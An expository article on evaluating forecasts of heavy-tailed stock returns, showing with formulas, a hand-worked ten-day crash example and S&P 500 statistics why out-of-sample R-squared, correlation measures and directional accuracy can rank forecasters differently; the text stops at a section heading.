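# Evaluating point forecasts of heavy-tailed returns: why out-of-sample R-squared, correlation and directional accuracy can disagree

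## What each measure computes and what heavy tails do to returns

A point forecast of a financial return is a single number that predicts how much the price of a stock, an index or a currency will change over the next day, month or year. Several common measures compare such forecasts with the actual returns. Out-of-sample R-squared compares the squared errors of the forecasts with those of a simple rule. Correlation measures whether high forecasts went with high returns. Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts with the right sign. These measures regularly disagree, even when calculated correctly. For example, the same year of daily forecasts can have a negative R-squared, a positive correlation and the right sign on more than half the days.

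The measures disagree mostly because they treat the size of the forecasts and the occasional very large return differently. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number can change R-squared a great deal but leaves correlation unchanged. A single very large return can outweigh months of ordinary ones in R-squared, but it counts as only one day in directional accuracy.

### The measures

Write $r_t$ for the return in period $t$: the proportional change in price, often minus the risk-free rate (what a safe short-term loan to the government would have paid). Some works use the change in the logarithm of the price instead, which is nearly the same for small moves. Write $f_t$ for the forecast and $b_t$ for the benchmark, the simple forecast that a model has to beat. The two usual benchmarks are the zero forecast, $b_t = 0$, which amounts to predicting no change in price, and the historical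 mean, the average return up to the period before. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use the historical mean and compute

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - f_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

on periods that played no part in fitting the forecast for them. A positive value means that the model had a lower average squared error than the benchmark. Put another way, the loss differential (the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, period by period) is positive on average. The statistic has no floor: as *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) notes, it runs from minus infinity to 1, while the familiar in-sample version lies between 0 and 1. A regression with an intercept can always fall back on the sample mean of the data it is fitting. On new data there is no such safety net.

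Whether out-of-sample R-squared uses zero or the mean return as its benchmark matters more at long horizons. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) gives a mean daily return of 0.024% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies, with a standard deviation of 1.22%. The mean is about a fiftieth of the standard deviation, so switching between the two benchmarks changes the denominator of R-squared by about 0.04%. Over a year, the mean is 5.94% and the standard deviation is 19.42%, and the difference is about 9%. A model of annual returns can therefore comfortably outperform a forecast of zero and still do worse than the historical mean.

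The Pearson correlation subtracts each series' mean before comparing them:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)(r_t-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2 \, \sum_t (r_t-\bar r)^2}}$$

The uncentred correlation leaves the means in:

$$c = \frac{\sum_t f_t r_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_t^2 \, \sum_t r_t^2}}$$

The numerator of $c$ measures the gain or loss from trading on the forecast. Someone who holds a position proportional to the forecast earns the timing return $f_t r_t$, so $c$ is positive exactly when the timing returns add up to a gain. The two correlations differ for a forecaster who issues the same small positive number every time. The Pearson correlation is undefined because the forecasts never vary. With the S&P 500 figures above, $c$ would be about 0.02 on daily returns and about 0.29 on annual ones, entirely because the market tends to rise.

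Rank correlation (Spearman's) is the Pearson formula with each value replaced by its place in the order, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_t$ is the gap between the rank of the forecast and the rank of the return. Investors who forecast many stocks at once often compute a correlation across the stocks on each date and call it the information coefficient, or IC, or "rank IC" if they use ranks.

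Directional accuracy is the fraction of periods in which $f_t$ and $r_t$ have the same sign. Studies differ in how they treat periods when either is exactly zero.

Doubling every forecast leaves both correlations, the rank correlation and the directional accuracy unchanged, but it can turn a positive R-squared negative. Adding half a percentage point to every forecast leaves the Pearson and rank correlations unchanged, but all the other measures can change. The Pearson correlation therefore doesn't depend on the size or level of the forecasts. Two other numbers capture what it leaves out. The mean error is the average of return minus forecast, and the forecast scale $k$ is the root-mean-square size of the forecasts divided by that of the returns. Together, $c$ and $k$ determine the R-squared against the zero forecast.

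### Which forecast is best depends on the measure

Suppose a stock will rise 1% with probability 0.6 and fall 2% with probability 0.4. Its mean return is −0.2% and its median return is +1%. The errors below are in percentage points, except in the second column, where they are in squared percentage points.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
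| −0.2% (the mean) | 2.16 | 1.44 | 40% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.40 | no sign |
| +1% (the median) | 3.60 | 1.20 | 60% |

Both forecasters know the probabilities exactly. Over a long run of such periods, the forecast of −0.2% would have an R-squared of about +1.8% relative to a forecast of zero but the wrong sign most of the time, while the forecast of +1% would have an R-squared of about −64% but the right sign most of the time.

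If a return has mean $\mu$ given what the forecaster knows at the time, the expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is the return's variance plus $(\mu - f)^2$. Only the second term depends on the forecast, so the best forecast is the conditional mean, $f = \mu$. For absolute error, raising the forecast slightly increases the error when the return lands below it and reduces the error when the return lands above it. These effects balance where half the probability lies on each side, so the best forecast is the conditional median. Directional accuracy depends only on the forecast's sign, so the best forecast is any positive number if a rise is more likely than a fall, and any negative number if a fall is more likely.

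*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) generalizes this. A scoring function converts a forecast $f$ and an outcome $r$ into a penalty. It is consistent for the mean if forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected penalty whatever the distribution, and consistency for the median or any other summary is defined the same way. Under mild conditions, the functions consistent for the mean are those of the form $\phi(r) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(r-f)$ with $\phi$ convex. Squared error is the case $\phi(x) = x^2$. Absolute error is consistent for the median.

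Gneiting's simulation shows how a score that doesn't match the forecast can favor a worse forecaster. The target is the square of a normal variable whose variance changes from day to day and averages 1. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows each day's variance and forecasts it, which is the true conditional mean. Another, the "pessimist", forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Each day's distribution has a long right tail, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and a forecaster who issues that median has an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting advises telling forecasters the scoring function in advance, or asking them for a specific quantity such as the mean and scoring them with a function consistent for it.

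Daily stock returns are far less lopsided than that target, but their mean is so close to zero that a little skewness is enough to put the mean and the median on opposite sides of zero. *Lévy-Flow Models* reports a skewness of −0.35 for the S&P 500, meaning the tail of losses is somewhat longer than the tail of gains. In such a market, a forecaster who minimises squared error and one who maximises directional accuracy can reasonably predict opposite signs for the same day.

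### Heavy tails, jumps and clusters

Large returns are much more common than a normal distribution would imply. They are usually described by a power law, in which the probability that a return exceeds $x$ in absolute size falls off like $x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. A smaller tail index $\alpha$ means heavier tails. In the survey *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, Gabaix reports a slope of about 3.1 for 12 million 15-minute returns on the 1,000 largest US companies, with a good fit from 2 up to 80 standard deviations. With an index of 3, a move of more than 10 standard deviations is $5^3 = 125$ times rarer than a move of more than 2, compared with about $3 \times 10^{21}$ times rarer under a normal distribution. Gabaix also notes that the crashes of 1929 and 1987 do not look like outliers from the power law for daily returns.

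A tail index of 3 is a rule of thumb. *Financial time-series analysis* (2007) quotes 3.01 for gains and 2.84 for losses. *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing* (2016) estimates 3.98 for the S&P 500 and cites a range of 2 to 5 for most data sets, while *Lévy-Flow Models* gets 2.52 for the same index. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) concludes that the tail index varies too much to be called a law. Part of the spread comes from the estimation method. The usual one, the Hill estimator, averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest observations to a threshold, then takes the reciprocal. It uses a small fraction of the data and depends on the choice of threshold.

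Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, study 9,179 daily S&P 500 losses from January 1990 to June 2026, counting gains as negative losses. In log terms, the worst day was a loss of 12.8% and the best a gain of 11.0%. They estimate the tail index at about 3.3 (a reciprocal of 0.30). Their estimates range over time from roughly 2.4 to 4.6, but their test does not reject a constant index for the raw losses.

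*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) states that the average of $|r|^p$ is finite for every power $p$ below the tail index and infinite for every power above it. With an index near 3, the variance (power 2) is finite and the fourth moment (power 4) is infinite. R-squared is therefore meaningful, because its denominator converges to a finite number. The denominator converges slowly, though, because the precision of an average of squared returns depends on the fourth moment. Equivalently, as Frederiksen and colleagues note, squaring a forecast error halves its tail index, so an index of 3 becomes 1.5, and a variable with an index of 1.5 has a finite mean but infinite variance. Its sample average approaches the true mean at a rate of about $n^{-1/3}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the estimation error takes about eight times as much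 data instead of four.

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2026) face the same difficulty when they estimate volatility from intraday prices in *Filtering without recursion and some of its uses in financial economics*. They expect an estimator based on linear filtering to converge very slowly when the tail index is below 4. Of the 53 stocks whose filtering residuals they examined, 47 had an index below 4.

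Sample kurtosis needs the same caution. Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Li and Peng report 13.8 for their S&P 500 losses. If the true fourth moment is infinite, 13.8 does not estimate a fixed quantity, and sample kurtosis will tend to rise as the sample gets longer.

Large returns come in two patterns, jumps and volatility clustering. A jump is a sudden move far larger than the ordinary moves around it. The standard example is 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day (Malevergne and Sornette, 2018, *Investigating Extreme Dependences*). Volatility clustering is the tendency of large moves of either sign to follow large moves. *Financial time-series analysis* describes the correlation between absolute returns on different days as decaying as a power of the number of days between them, with an exponent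 of 0.1 to 0.3. At an exponent of 0.2, the correlation between returns 100 days apart would still be about 40% of the correlation between returns one day apart.

Li and Peng's data allow a rough split between the two. They fit a GARCH model, which predicts each day's volatility from the previous day's volatility and squared return, and then divide each loss by its predicted volatility to remove the clustering. The excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) falls from about 11 to about 2, and the tail index rises from 3.3 to about 4.7. Most of the heaviness in the S&P 500's tails therefore seems to come from changing volatility, with a remainder that the GARCH model does not predict. The overall scale of the moves rises in a crisis, but they did not find fatter tails: the reciprocal of the tail index averaged 0.304 in crisis periods and 0.312 in calm ones.

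Volatility clustering makes the size of the next move partly predictable but gives little information about its direction. It also groups the days with the greatest weight together, so a sample holds less independent information than its length suggests.

### How much one extreme day weighs

If S&P 500 returns have their usual standard deviation of 1.22% on 251 of a year's 252 trading days, and the index falls 12.8% on the remaining day, that fall is about 10.5 standard deviations below the mean.

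In the denominator of R-squared against zero, the crash's squared return contributes as much as 110 ordinary days and makes up about 30% of the year's total. The numerator contains nearly the same large square, because any sensible forecast for the day was small. Most of it cancels in the comparison, since $r^2 - (r-f)^2 = 2fr - f^2$, but the remainder is still considerable. If the typical forecast is a tenth of a standard deviation, 0.122%, then a forecast of that size with the right sign on the crash day adds about 0.6 percentage points to the year's R-squared, and one with the wrong sign subtracts about as much, a difference of about 1.2 points.

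The crash adds its return times that day's forecast to the numerator of the correlation, so its effect there is proportional to its size. A forecast of typical size adds about 0.035 to the uncentred correlation if its sign is right and subtracts about 0.035 if its sign is wrong. This gap of 0.07 is slightly more than the ordinary sampling error of a correlation over 252 days, about 0.063. The crash also inflates the denominator, so if the forecast for that day was close to zero, the correlation from the other 251 days shrinks by about a sixth.

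Ranking the returns limits the crash's influence. The crash gets the lowest of 252 ranks, about 1.7 standard deviations from the middle rank, and a 3% fall would have received the same rank if it had been the year's worst. In directional accuracy, the crash counts as one day out of 252, or 0.4 percentage points, the same as a day on which the index moved 0.01%.

### Rank against Pearson correlation

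This robustness is the usual argument for rank correlation. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) tested it by simulation in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, drawing 100,000 samples at each of 25 sample sizes between 5 and 1,000. For normal variables with a true correlation of 0.2, the rank correlation was 0.7% noisier than the Pearson correlation. For variables with a kurtosis of 9 and a true correlation of 0.4, the Pearson correlation was noisier, with a standard deviation 26% larger at 213 observations and 27% larger at 1,000.

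They also drew repeated samples of 200 from real data. On items from a driver questionnaire with an average kurtosis of about 12, not far from the S&P 500's, the Pearson correlation varied 18% more than the rank correlation. On light-tailed aptitude tests it varied about 6% less. Separately, they added a single point, anywhere within 5 standard deviations on either axis, to 200 normal observations. Depending on the point's position, the Pearson correlation moved from 0.231 to between 0.100 and 0.312, while the rank correlation, which started at 0.222, stayed between 0.204 and 0.233.

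These results carry over to return forecasts only in part, because correlations between forecasts and returns are usually much closer to zero than 0.4. When de Winter and colleagues lowered the true correlation of their high-kurtosis variables to 0.2, the Pearson correlation's excess noise at 1,000 observations dropped from 27% to 15.5%. Theory implies that this excess keeps shrinking as the true correlation approaches zero. If forecasts and returns are independent and both have finite variance, the Pearson correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in large samples, however high the kurtosis. But if the sizes of forecasts and returns are related, the variance of the correlation changes by the factor $E(f^2r^2)/\left(E(f^2)\,E(r^2)\right)$, which is above 1 when large forecasts tend to coincide with large returns of either sign. Many forecasting models take recent returns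 as inputs and so produce larger forecasts in volatile weeks, which means rank correlation is probably still the steadier measure for them.

Malevergne and Sornette point out that Spearman's coefficient depends only on how two variables move together and not on the distribution of either one. A crash therefore cannot distort it, but it also doesn't measure how much money the crash cost. A forecaster who ranks 249 ordinary days slightly better than chance and is badly wrong on the three worst days can end the year with a positive rank correlation and a negative total timing return.

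## Ten days with one crash, worked by hand

In this example of ten made-up days, which is small enough to check by hand, every measure conflicts with at least one other. The return is +1% on five days, −1% on four and −10% on one. Two sets of forecasts, A and B, contain only +0.5% and −0.5%, so variation in forecast size can't affect the results.

| Return | Days | A forecasts +0.5 / −0.5 | B forecasts +0.5 / −0.5 |
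|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 5 | 5 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| −1% | 4 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| −10% | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

A has the right sign on eight of the nine ordinary days and the wrong sign on the crash. B has the right sign on three of the nine ordinary days and on the crash.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Directional accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Rank correlation | +0.50 | −0.08 |
| Pearson correlation | +0.02 | +0.22 |
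| Uncentred correlation, $c$ | −0.09 | +0.21 |
| Forecast scale, $k$ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| R-squared against zero | −5.0% | +4.1% |
| Mean absolute error (zero forecast: 1.90) | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Mean error, in percentage points | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Sum of timing returns | −1.5% | +3.5% |
| R-squared without the crash day | +52.8% | −58.3% |

Forecast A has an error of 0.5 on eight days, 1.5 on one day and 10.5 on the day of the crash. The squared errors add up to 2 + 2.25 + 110.25 = 114.5. Those of the zero forecast add up to 9 + 100 = 109, so A's R-squared is 1 − 114.5/109 = −5.0%. B's squared errors add up to 0.75 + 13.5 + 90.25 = 104.5, so its R-squared is 4.1%. The timing returns assume a trader who goes long or short with half of a fixed stake each day, in the direction of the forecast. That trader loses 1.5% of the stake with A and makes 3.5% with B.

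In the rank correlation, tied values share the average of their ranks, as de Winter and colleagues describe, so the four −1% days all get rank 3.5 and the five +1% days all get rank 8. The shortcut formula with squared rank differences is not valid when there are ties. Here it would give +0.64 for A and +0.15 for B, and the sign for B is wrong. The figures in the table come from applying the Pearson formula to the averaged ranks.

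A gets the sign right on five more ordinary days than B, but only B gets it right on the crash day. A therefore scores better on any measure that gives the crash less weight than five ordinary days. Directional accuracy gives the crash the same weight as one ordinary day. Rank correlation gives it the weight of about two, because its rank is 4.5 places from the middle and the other days' ranks are 2 or 2.5 places away. Squared error gives it the weight of ten, because a wrong sign adds 20 more to the sum than a right one on the crash day (110.25 against 90.25) and 2 more on an ordinary day (2.25 against 0.25).

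### The identity linking R-squared, correlation and scale

Squaring the error gives $(r_t - f_t)^2 = r_t^2 - 2f_t r_t + f_t^2$. Adding this up over all days and dividing by the benchmark's sum, $\sum_t r_t^2$, turns the R-squared against zero into

$$R^2 = \frac{2\sum_t f_t r_t - \sum_t f_t^2}{\sum_t r_t^2}.$$

The definitions of $c$ and $k$ imply that $ck = \sum_t f_t r_t / \sum_t r_t^2$ and $k^2 = \sum_t f_t^2/\sum_t r_t^2$. So

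$$R^2 = 2ck - k^2 = c^2 - (c-k)^2.$$

This formula is exact on any data set, whatever the distribution of returns and however many crashes there are. For B, it gives $2 \times 0.212 \times 0.151 - 0.151^2 = 0.041$, as in the table.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, give the same relation in trading terms. A forecast's mean squared error equals the mean squared return, minus twice the average timing return, plus the average squared position, which they call leverage. Higher timing returns lower the error, and larger positions raise it.

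Two limits follow from the identity. R-squared cannot exceed $c^2$, and it reaches that value only when $k = c$. It is positive only when $k$ lies between 0 and $2c$, so no forecast with a negative $c$ can beat the zero forecast, however small it is. Take a forecast with $c = 0.05$ on an index whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.22%, the S&P 500's figure:

| Forecast scale $k$ | Typical forecast | R-squared |
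|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06% | +0.25% |
| 0.10 | 0.12% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.24% | −2.0% |

All three rows could come from the same model with its output multiplied by 1, 2 and 4. A forecast of a quarter of a percent is four times as large as a correlation of 0.05 can justify, even though it doesn't look too large for an index that moves about 1% a day.

Doubling the ideal forecast size hurts R-squared more than halving it. Forecasts at half the ideal size still have three quarters of the maximum R-squared, and shrinking them further only lowers it towards zero. At twice the ideal size R-squared is already zero, and beyond that it is negative, with a loss that grows with the square of $k$. Someone unsure of the right size therefore does better to err on the small side.

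In the ten-day example, the best multiplier for B is $c/k = 1.4$, which changes its forecasts to ±0.7% and raises its R-squared from 4.1% to $c^2 = 4.5\%$. Tripling B's original forecasts to ±1.5% would lower its R-squared to −1.4%. For A, $c$ is negative, so every positive multiplier gives a negative R-squared, and the best non-negative multiplier is zero.

### What changes with a non-zero benchmark

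The identity still holds if we first subtract the benchmark $b_t$ from both series, replacing $f_t$ with $f_t - b_t$ and $r_t$ with $r_t - b_t$. Then $c$ and $k$ describe how the model departs from the benchmark. The right way to shrink a forecast is then to move it towards the benchmark rather than towards zero. Multiplying the original forecasts by a constant now changes $c$ as well as $k$.

Replacing the zero benchmark with a constant +0.024%, the S&P 500's mean daily return, makes little difference here. It raises A's R-squared from −5.0% to −4.6% and B's from +4.1% to +4.5%, because the new benchmark misses the crash by slightly more.

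If the benchmark is the mean return of the test period itself, the Pearson correlation takes the place of $c$ and an extra term appears:

$$R^2 = \rho^2 - (\rho - \kappa)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar r - \bar f}{s_r}\right)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the returns, $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the returns, and $\bar r - \bar f$ is the mean error. The ten returns average −0.9%. Against that benchmark A has an R-squared of −13.5% and B has −3.6%. B's mean error alone costs it 8.0 percentage points, more than the 4.5 it gains from the other two terms. This is a harsh comparison, though, since nobody could have known on the first day that the average would be −0.9%. A historical mean computed only from earlier returns avoids the problem.

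### Faults that rescaling can cure

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) gives a general method for separating the size and level of forecasts from the information in them. The method splits a forecast's average loss into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. For squared error, the terms come from regressing the outcomes on a constant and the forecast, as in the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, which checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Miscalibration is how much the loss falls when the regression's fitted values replace the original forecasts. Discrimination is how much lower the loss of those fitted values is than the loss of the best constant forecast. Uncertainty is the loss of that constant, which is the same for every forecaster.

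For the ten days, in squared percentage points, the split is:

| | Average squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 10.09 |
| B | 10.45 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 10.09 |

B's forecasts contain some information about these ten returns, but their level and size are wrong. A's forecasts contain almost none by this measure, so correcting their level and size would recover little.

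A miscalibrated forecast can still have a much lower loss than a better calibrated one if it discriminates better. Dimitriadis and Puke compare forecasts of the daily variance of S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022, scored with a loss suited to variances. A model built on intraday prices had an average loss of 1.775, against 2.522 for a standard GARCH model. Yet the Mincer-Zarnowitz test of calibration rejected the intraday model (p = 0.001) and not the GARCH model (p = 0.991). The miscalibration added only 0.034 to the intraday model's loss, while its better discrimination lowered its loss by 0.78 relative to the GARCH model.

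The method has two drawbacks for returns. The regression can have a negative slope, so forecasts that are reliably wrong can still get a positive discrimination score. For example, without the crash day, B is right on only three days of nine and still has a discrimination of 0.12. The method's significance tests also assume a central limit theorem for the losses, which does not hold in its usual form for squared errors when returns have a tail index near 3.

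Any rescaling also has a practical limit, because the best multiplier is known only after the fact and a forecaster has to estimate it from earlier data. In this example it cannot be estimated reliably, because the crash alone determines its sign, and therefore whether to follow a forecaster or bet against them. The best multiplier for A is −0.6 on all ten days and +1.6 without the crash, while for B it is +1.4 on all ten days and −0.7 without the crash.

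### Dependence on one day

No choice of $k$ fixes that second problem. The crash accounts for 100 of the 109 units in the sum of squared returns, or 92%. If A had forecast −0.5% for the crash instead of +0.5%, its R-squared would have been +13.3% instead of −5.0%, a difference of 18.3 percentage points. Going from the wrong sign to the right one on all nine ordinary days would raise R-squared by only 16.5 points.

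*Scale matters* (2021) uses this kind of share as a diagnostic, dividing the largest value of $|r|^p$ in a sample by the sum of all of them. As the sample grows, the ratio tends to zero if and only if the moment of order $p$ is finite. With a tail index of 3, the largest squared return grows roughly like $n^{2/3}$ and the sum of squares like $n$, so the ratio shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, the same slow rate as the error in an average of squared returns. A share of 92% therefore reflects a very short sample, but a sizeable share can persist for years.

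A single day can still have a large influence on statistics based on fourth powers, even in a long sample. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) reports that the kurtosis of a long series of daily S&P 500 returns drops from 21.51 to 15.37 when one day is removed. That day's log return was −0.229, which corresponds to the fall of about 20% on 19 October 1987.

### Is the crash signal or noise?

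The case for treating the crash as noise is that a coin toss would get its sign right half the time, so B's success there is almost no evidence of skill. A's record on the nine ordinary days is harder to get by luck, since a coin would get eight or more right with a probability of 10/512, about 2%. It would get three or fewer right, as B did, about 25% of the time. The ordinary days are therefore better evidence than the crash of who knows something about returns, and they favour A.

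The example also makes crashes far too common. The S&P 500 and its predecessor have fallen by 10% or more on only four days since 1923. A makes about 0.39% of the stake on an average ordinary day, so 13 such days make up the loss from one wrong call on a crash. If a crash comes once every few years instead of once in ten days, A is much better to trade on, as long as its accuracy lasts.

Even a forecaster with a sound view of a crisis needs some luck to get the sign right on the biggest days, because large falls and large rises tend to occur close together. On three successive trading days in March 2020, the index moved by −9.5%, +9.3% and −12.0%. A steady forecast of a falling market would have been correct overall but badly wrong on the middle day.

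One reason to treat the crash as signal is that it left a trader who followed A with a loss over these ten days. The mean return also includes the crash, so a forecast of the mean has to account for crashes. Finally, A's many small successes and one large failure may not be bad luck. Sellers of crash insurance have the same record, and so would a model that learned from calm years that recoveries follow dips. Such a model will be wrong on the next crash too, for the same reason.

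Ten days are too few to tell whether a correct crash call reflects skill or luck. We could find out by looking at more crashes, from a longer history or other markets, or by understanding why the model made its forecast on that day. It seems reasonable to treat a single correct crash call as noise when judging skill, and a single missed crash as a warning about risk, until there is some reason to think otherwise.

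### Trimming the crash

The simplest response to one dominant day is to drop it, which here reverses the verdict, with A at +52.8% and B at −58.3%. A common rule is to drop anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, but this can never remove anything from a sample of ten. *How big should a Stress Shock be?* (2019) cites the economist Paul Samuelson's result that no value among $N$ can lie more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, which for ten days is exactly 3. The crash lies 2.86 standard deviations away because it inflates the standard deviation itself. A rule based on medians would flag it, since the median return is 0, the median distance from it is 1, and the crash is ten times that far away.

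A deeper problem with trimming is that it selects days by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies the opposite practice, judging forecasters only on extreme events. In its simulation, the outcome is a predictable part with variance 1/3 plus noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

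The same logic applies to dropping the extremes. Suppose every day has a 50% chance of +1%, a 40% chance of −1% and a 10% chance of −10%. A forecaster who knows this and wants the lowest squared error forecasts the mean, −0.9%, every day. On the ten days, that forecast has an R-squared of +7.4%, better than A or B. With the crash trimmed, its R-squared is −101%, and the best constant forecast becomes +0.11%, the mean return given no crash. Trimming therefore favors a forecaster who ignores crashes over one who accounts for them correctly.

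Lerch and colleagues find that the dilemma arises when predictability is weak and disappears when the signal is strong. In the simulation above, perfect knowledge of the signal gives an R-squared of about a third. Daily returns are much less predictable, since a $c$ of 0.05 caps R-squared at 0.25%, so the dilemma is much more likely to arise with them.

Selecting days by what was known beforehand does not have this flaw. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping the cases by the forecast and averaging the outcomes in each group. The average returns are then:

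| | After a forecast of +0.5% | After a forecast of −0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A, all ten days | −0.86% | −1.00% |
| A, without the crash | +0.67% | −1.00% |
| B, all ten days | −0.20% | −1.60% |
| B, without the crash | −0.20% | +0.50% |

This layout shows which group of days the crash affects, but it doesn't remove the crash's influence. With A, the crash turns a good group of "up" days into a bad one, and with B, it is the only reason the "down" days were bad. An analyst could also exclude days by a rule fixed in advance, such as dropping days after a large jump in volatility, and the comparison would still be fair for the remaining days.

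### Rank measures, absolute error and Huber loss

Rank correlation keeps the crash in the sample but limits its weight, so A's +0.50 reflects real agreement on the nine ordinary days and does not depend on the size of the crash.

Each forecast here is smaller in size than the return it predicts, so a right sign lowers the absolute error by the size of the forecast, relative to forecasting zero, and a wrong sign raises it by the same amount. The crash therefore counts the same as any other day. A has six more right signs than wrong ones, at 0.5 each, so its total absolute error is 3 below the zero forecast's 19. When forecasts are all the same size, mean absolute error is directional accuracy on a different scale. For daily returns, where forecasts are nearly always much smaller than the returns themselves, it is close to directional accuracy weighted by the size of the forecast. Mean absolute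 error is robust, but it adds less to directional accuracy than it may appear to, and because it targets the median, it is of little use for judging forecasts of a mean that depends on crashes.

Huber loss is half the squared error for errors up to a threshold $a$, and grows linearly, like absolute error, beyond it. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for temperatures. The bureau thought the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, but absolute error ranks these the opposite way. It also thought that errors of 9°C and 0°C were better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, but squared error ranks these the opposite way. With a threshold of 3°C, Huber loss ranks both pairs as the bureau wanted.

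Taggart calls the forecast with the lowest expected Huber loss the Huber mean. It approaches the median as the threshold shrinks and the mean as the threshold grows, and it does not depend on the far tails. For the ten returns and a threshold of 3 points, it is −0.22%, compared with a mean of −0.9%. Ignoring the far tails helps when they are hard to model, but it is a drawback for someone who will bear the whole loss. Taggart also shows that the Huber mean is the right target for investment decisions whose profits and losses are capped, so Huber loss suits a trader whose contracts limit the loss on any day.

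The ranking of A and B depends on the threshold $a$. When $a$ is between 1.5 and 9.5 points, the crash counts as much as exactly $a$ ordinary days, so A has the lower loss if $a$ is below 5 and B has the lower loss if it is above 5. A beats the zero forecast when $a$ is below 4.75, and B beats it when $a$ is above 5.25. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the returns can therefore choose the winner. The bureau chose its 3°C threshold based on its view of which errors matter, and a threshold for returns needs a similar reason, such as the size of loss at which a trader would have to close the position.

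## Two US stock indices: what directional accuracy implies for R-squared

In the ten-day example, Forecaster A got the sign right on 80% of days but had a negative R-squared because one crash dominated the very short sample. Over thousands of days, a given directional accuracy should correspond to a typical R-squared. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample $R^2$ and Directional Accuracy* (Zhang, 2026) derives this typical value and checks it by simulation on the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average. A forecaster who gets the sign right on 55% of days can expect an R-squared of only about 0.5% against the zero forecast, even with forecasts of the best possible size.

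### From the share of right signs to R-squared

Let $M_t = |r_t|$ be the size of the return and $D_t$ the sign of the forecast, +1 or −1. If the sign is right, the return is $D_t M_t$, and if it is wrong, the return is $-D_t M_t$. Let $p$ be the probability of a right sign. The best forecast for squared error is the conditional mean,

$$f_t = D_t\left[\,p\,E_t(M_t \mid \text{right}) - (1-p)\,E_t(M_t \mid \text{wrong})\right],$$

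where $E_t$ is the expectation given what the forecaster knows beforehand. Zhang assumes that being right is independent of the size of the move, and that $p$ is the same every day. The two averages in the brackets are then equal, so

$$f_t = D_t\,(2p-1)\,E_t(M_t).$$

Someone who is right 55% of the time should therefore forecast a tenth of the expected size of the move.

Zhang also writes the size of the move as $M_t = \sigma_t |z_t|$, where $\sigma_t$ is the volatility that the forecaster can predict for that day and $z_t$ is the unpredictable rest. If $m$ is the average of $|z_t|$, then $f_t = D_t(2p-1)\sigma_t m$. The error of a conditional mean is uncorrelated with the forecast, so the average squared return is the average squared forecast plus the average squared error. R-squared against zero is then the average squared forecast divided by the average squared return:

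$$R^2 = \frac{E(f_t^2)}{E(r_t^2)} = \kappa\,(2p-1)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{m^2\,E(\sigma_t^2)}{E(r_t^2)}.$$

When $p = 1$, $\kappa$ is the R-squared of a forecaster who gets every sign right but knows only the typical size of each day's move. If every move were as large as predicted, $\kappa$ would be 1. For normal $z_t$ it is $2/\pi$, about 0.64. Heavy tails lower it because a few huge moves add a lot to the average squared return and little to the average absolute return. Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow. A Student t distribution gives 0.54 with a tail index of 5 and 0.50 with a tail index of 4. Li and Peng found a tail index of about 4.7 for S&P 500 losses after removing volatility clustering, which fits Zhang's S&P 500 estimate.

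| Directional accuracy | Dow, $\kappa = 0.48$ | S&P 500, $\kappa = 0.55$ | Normal, $\kappa = 0.64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 55% | 0.48% | 0.55% | 0.64% |
| 60% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

Zhang cites a survey in which the directional accuracy of financial forecasts is typically between 55% and 60%. The implied R-squared depends on the square of the edge over a coin toss, so a small edge gives a very small R-squared. A drop in accuracy from 55% to 52% cuts the edge by 60% and the R-squared by 84%.

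### Three ways of sizing the forecasts

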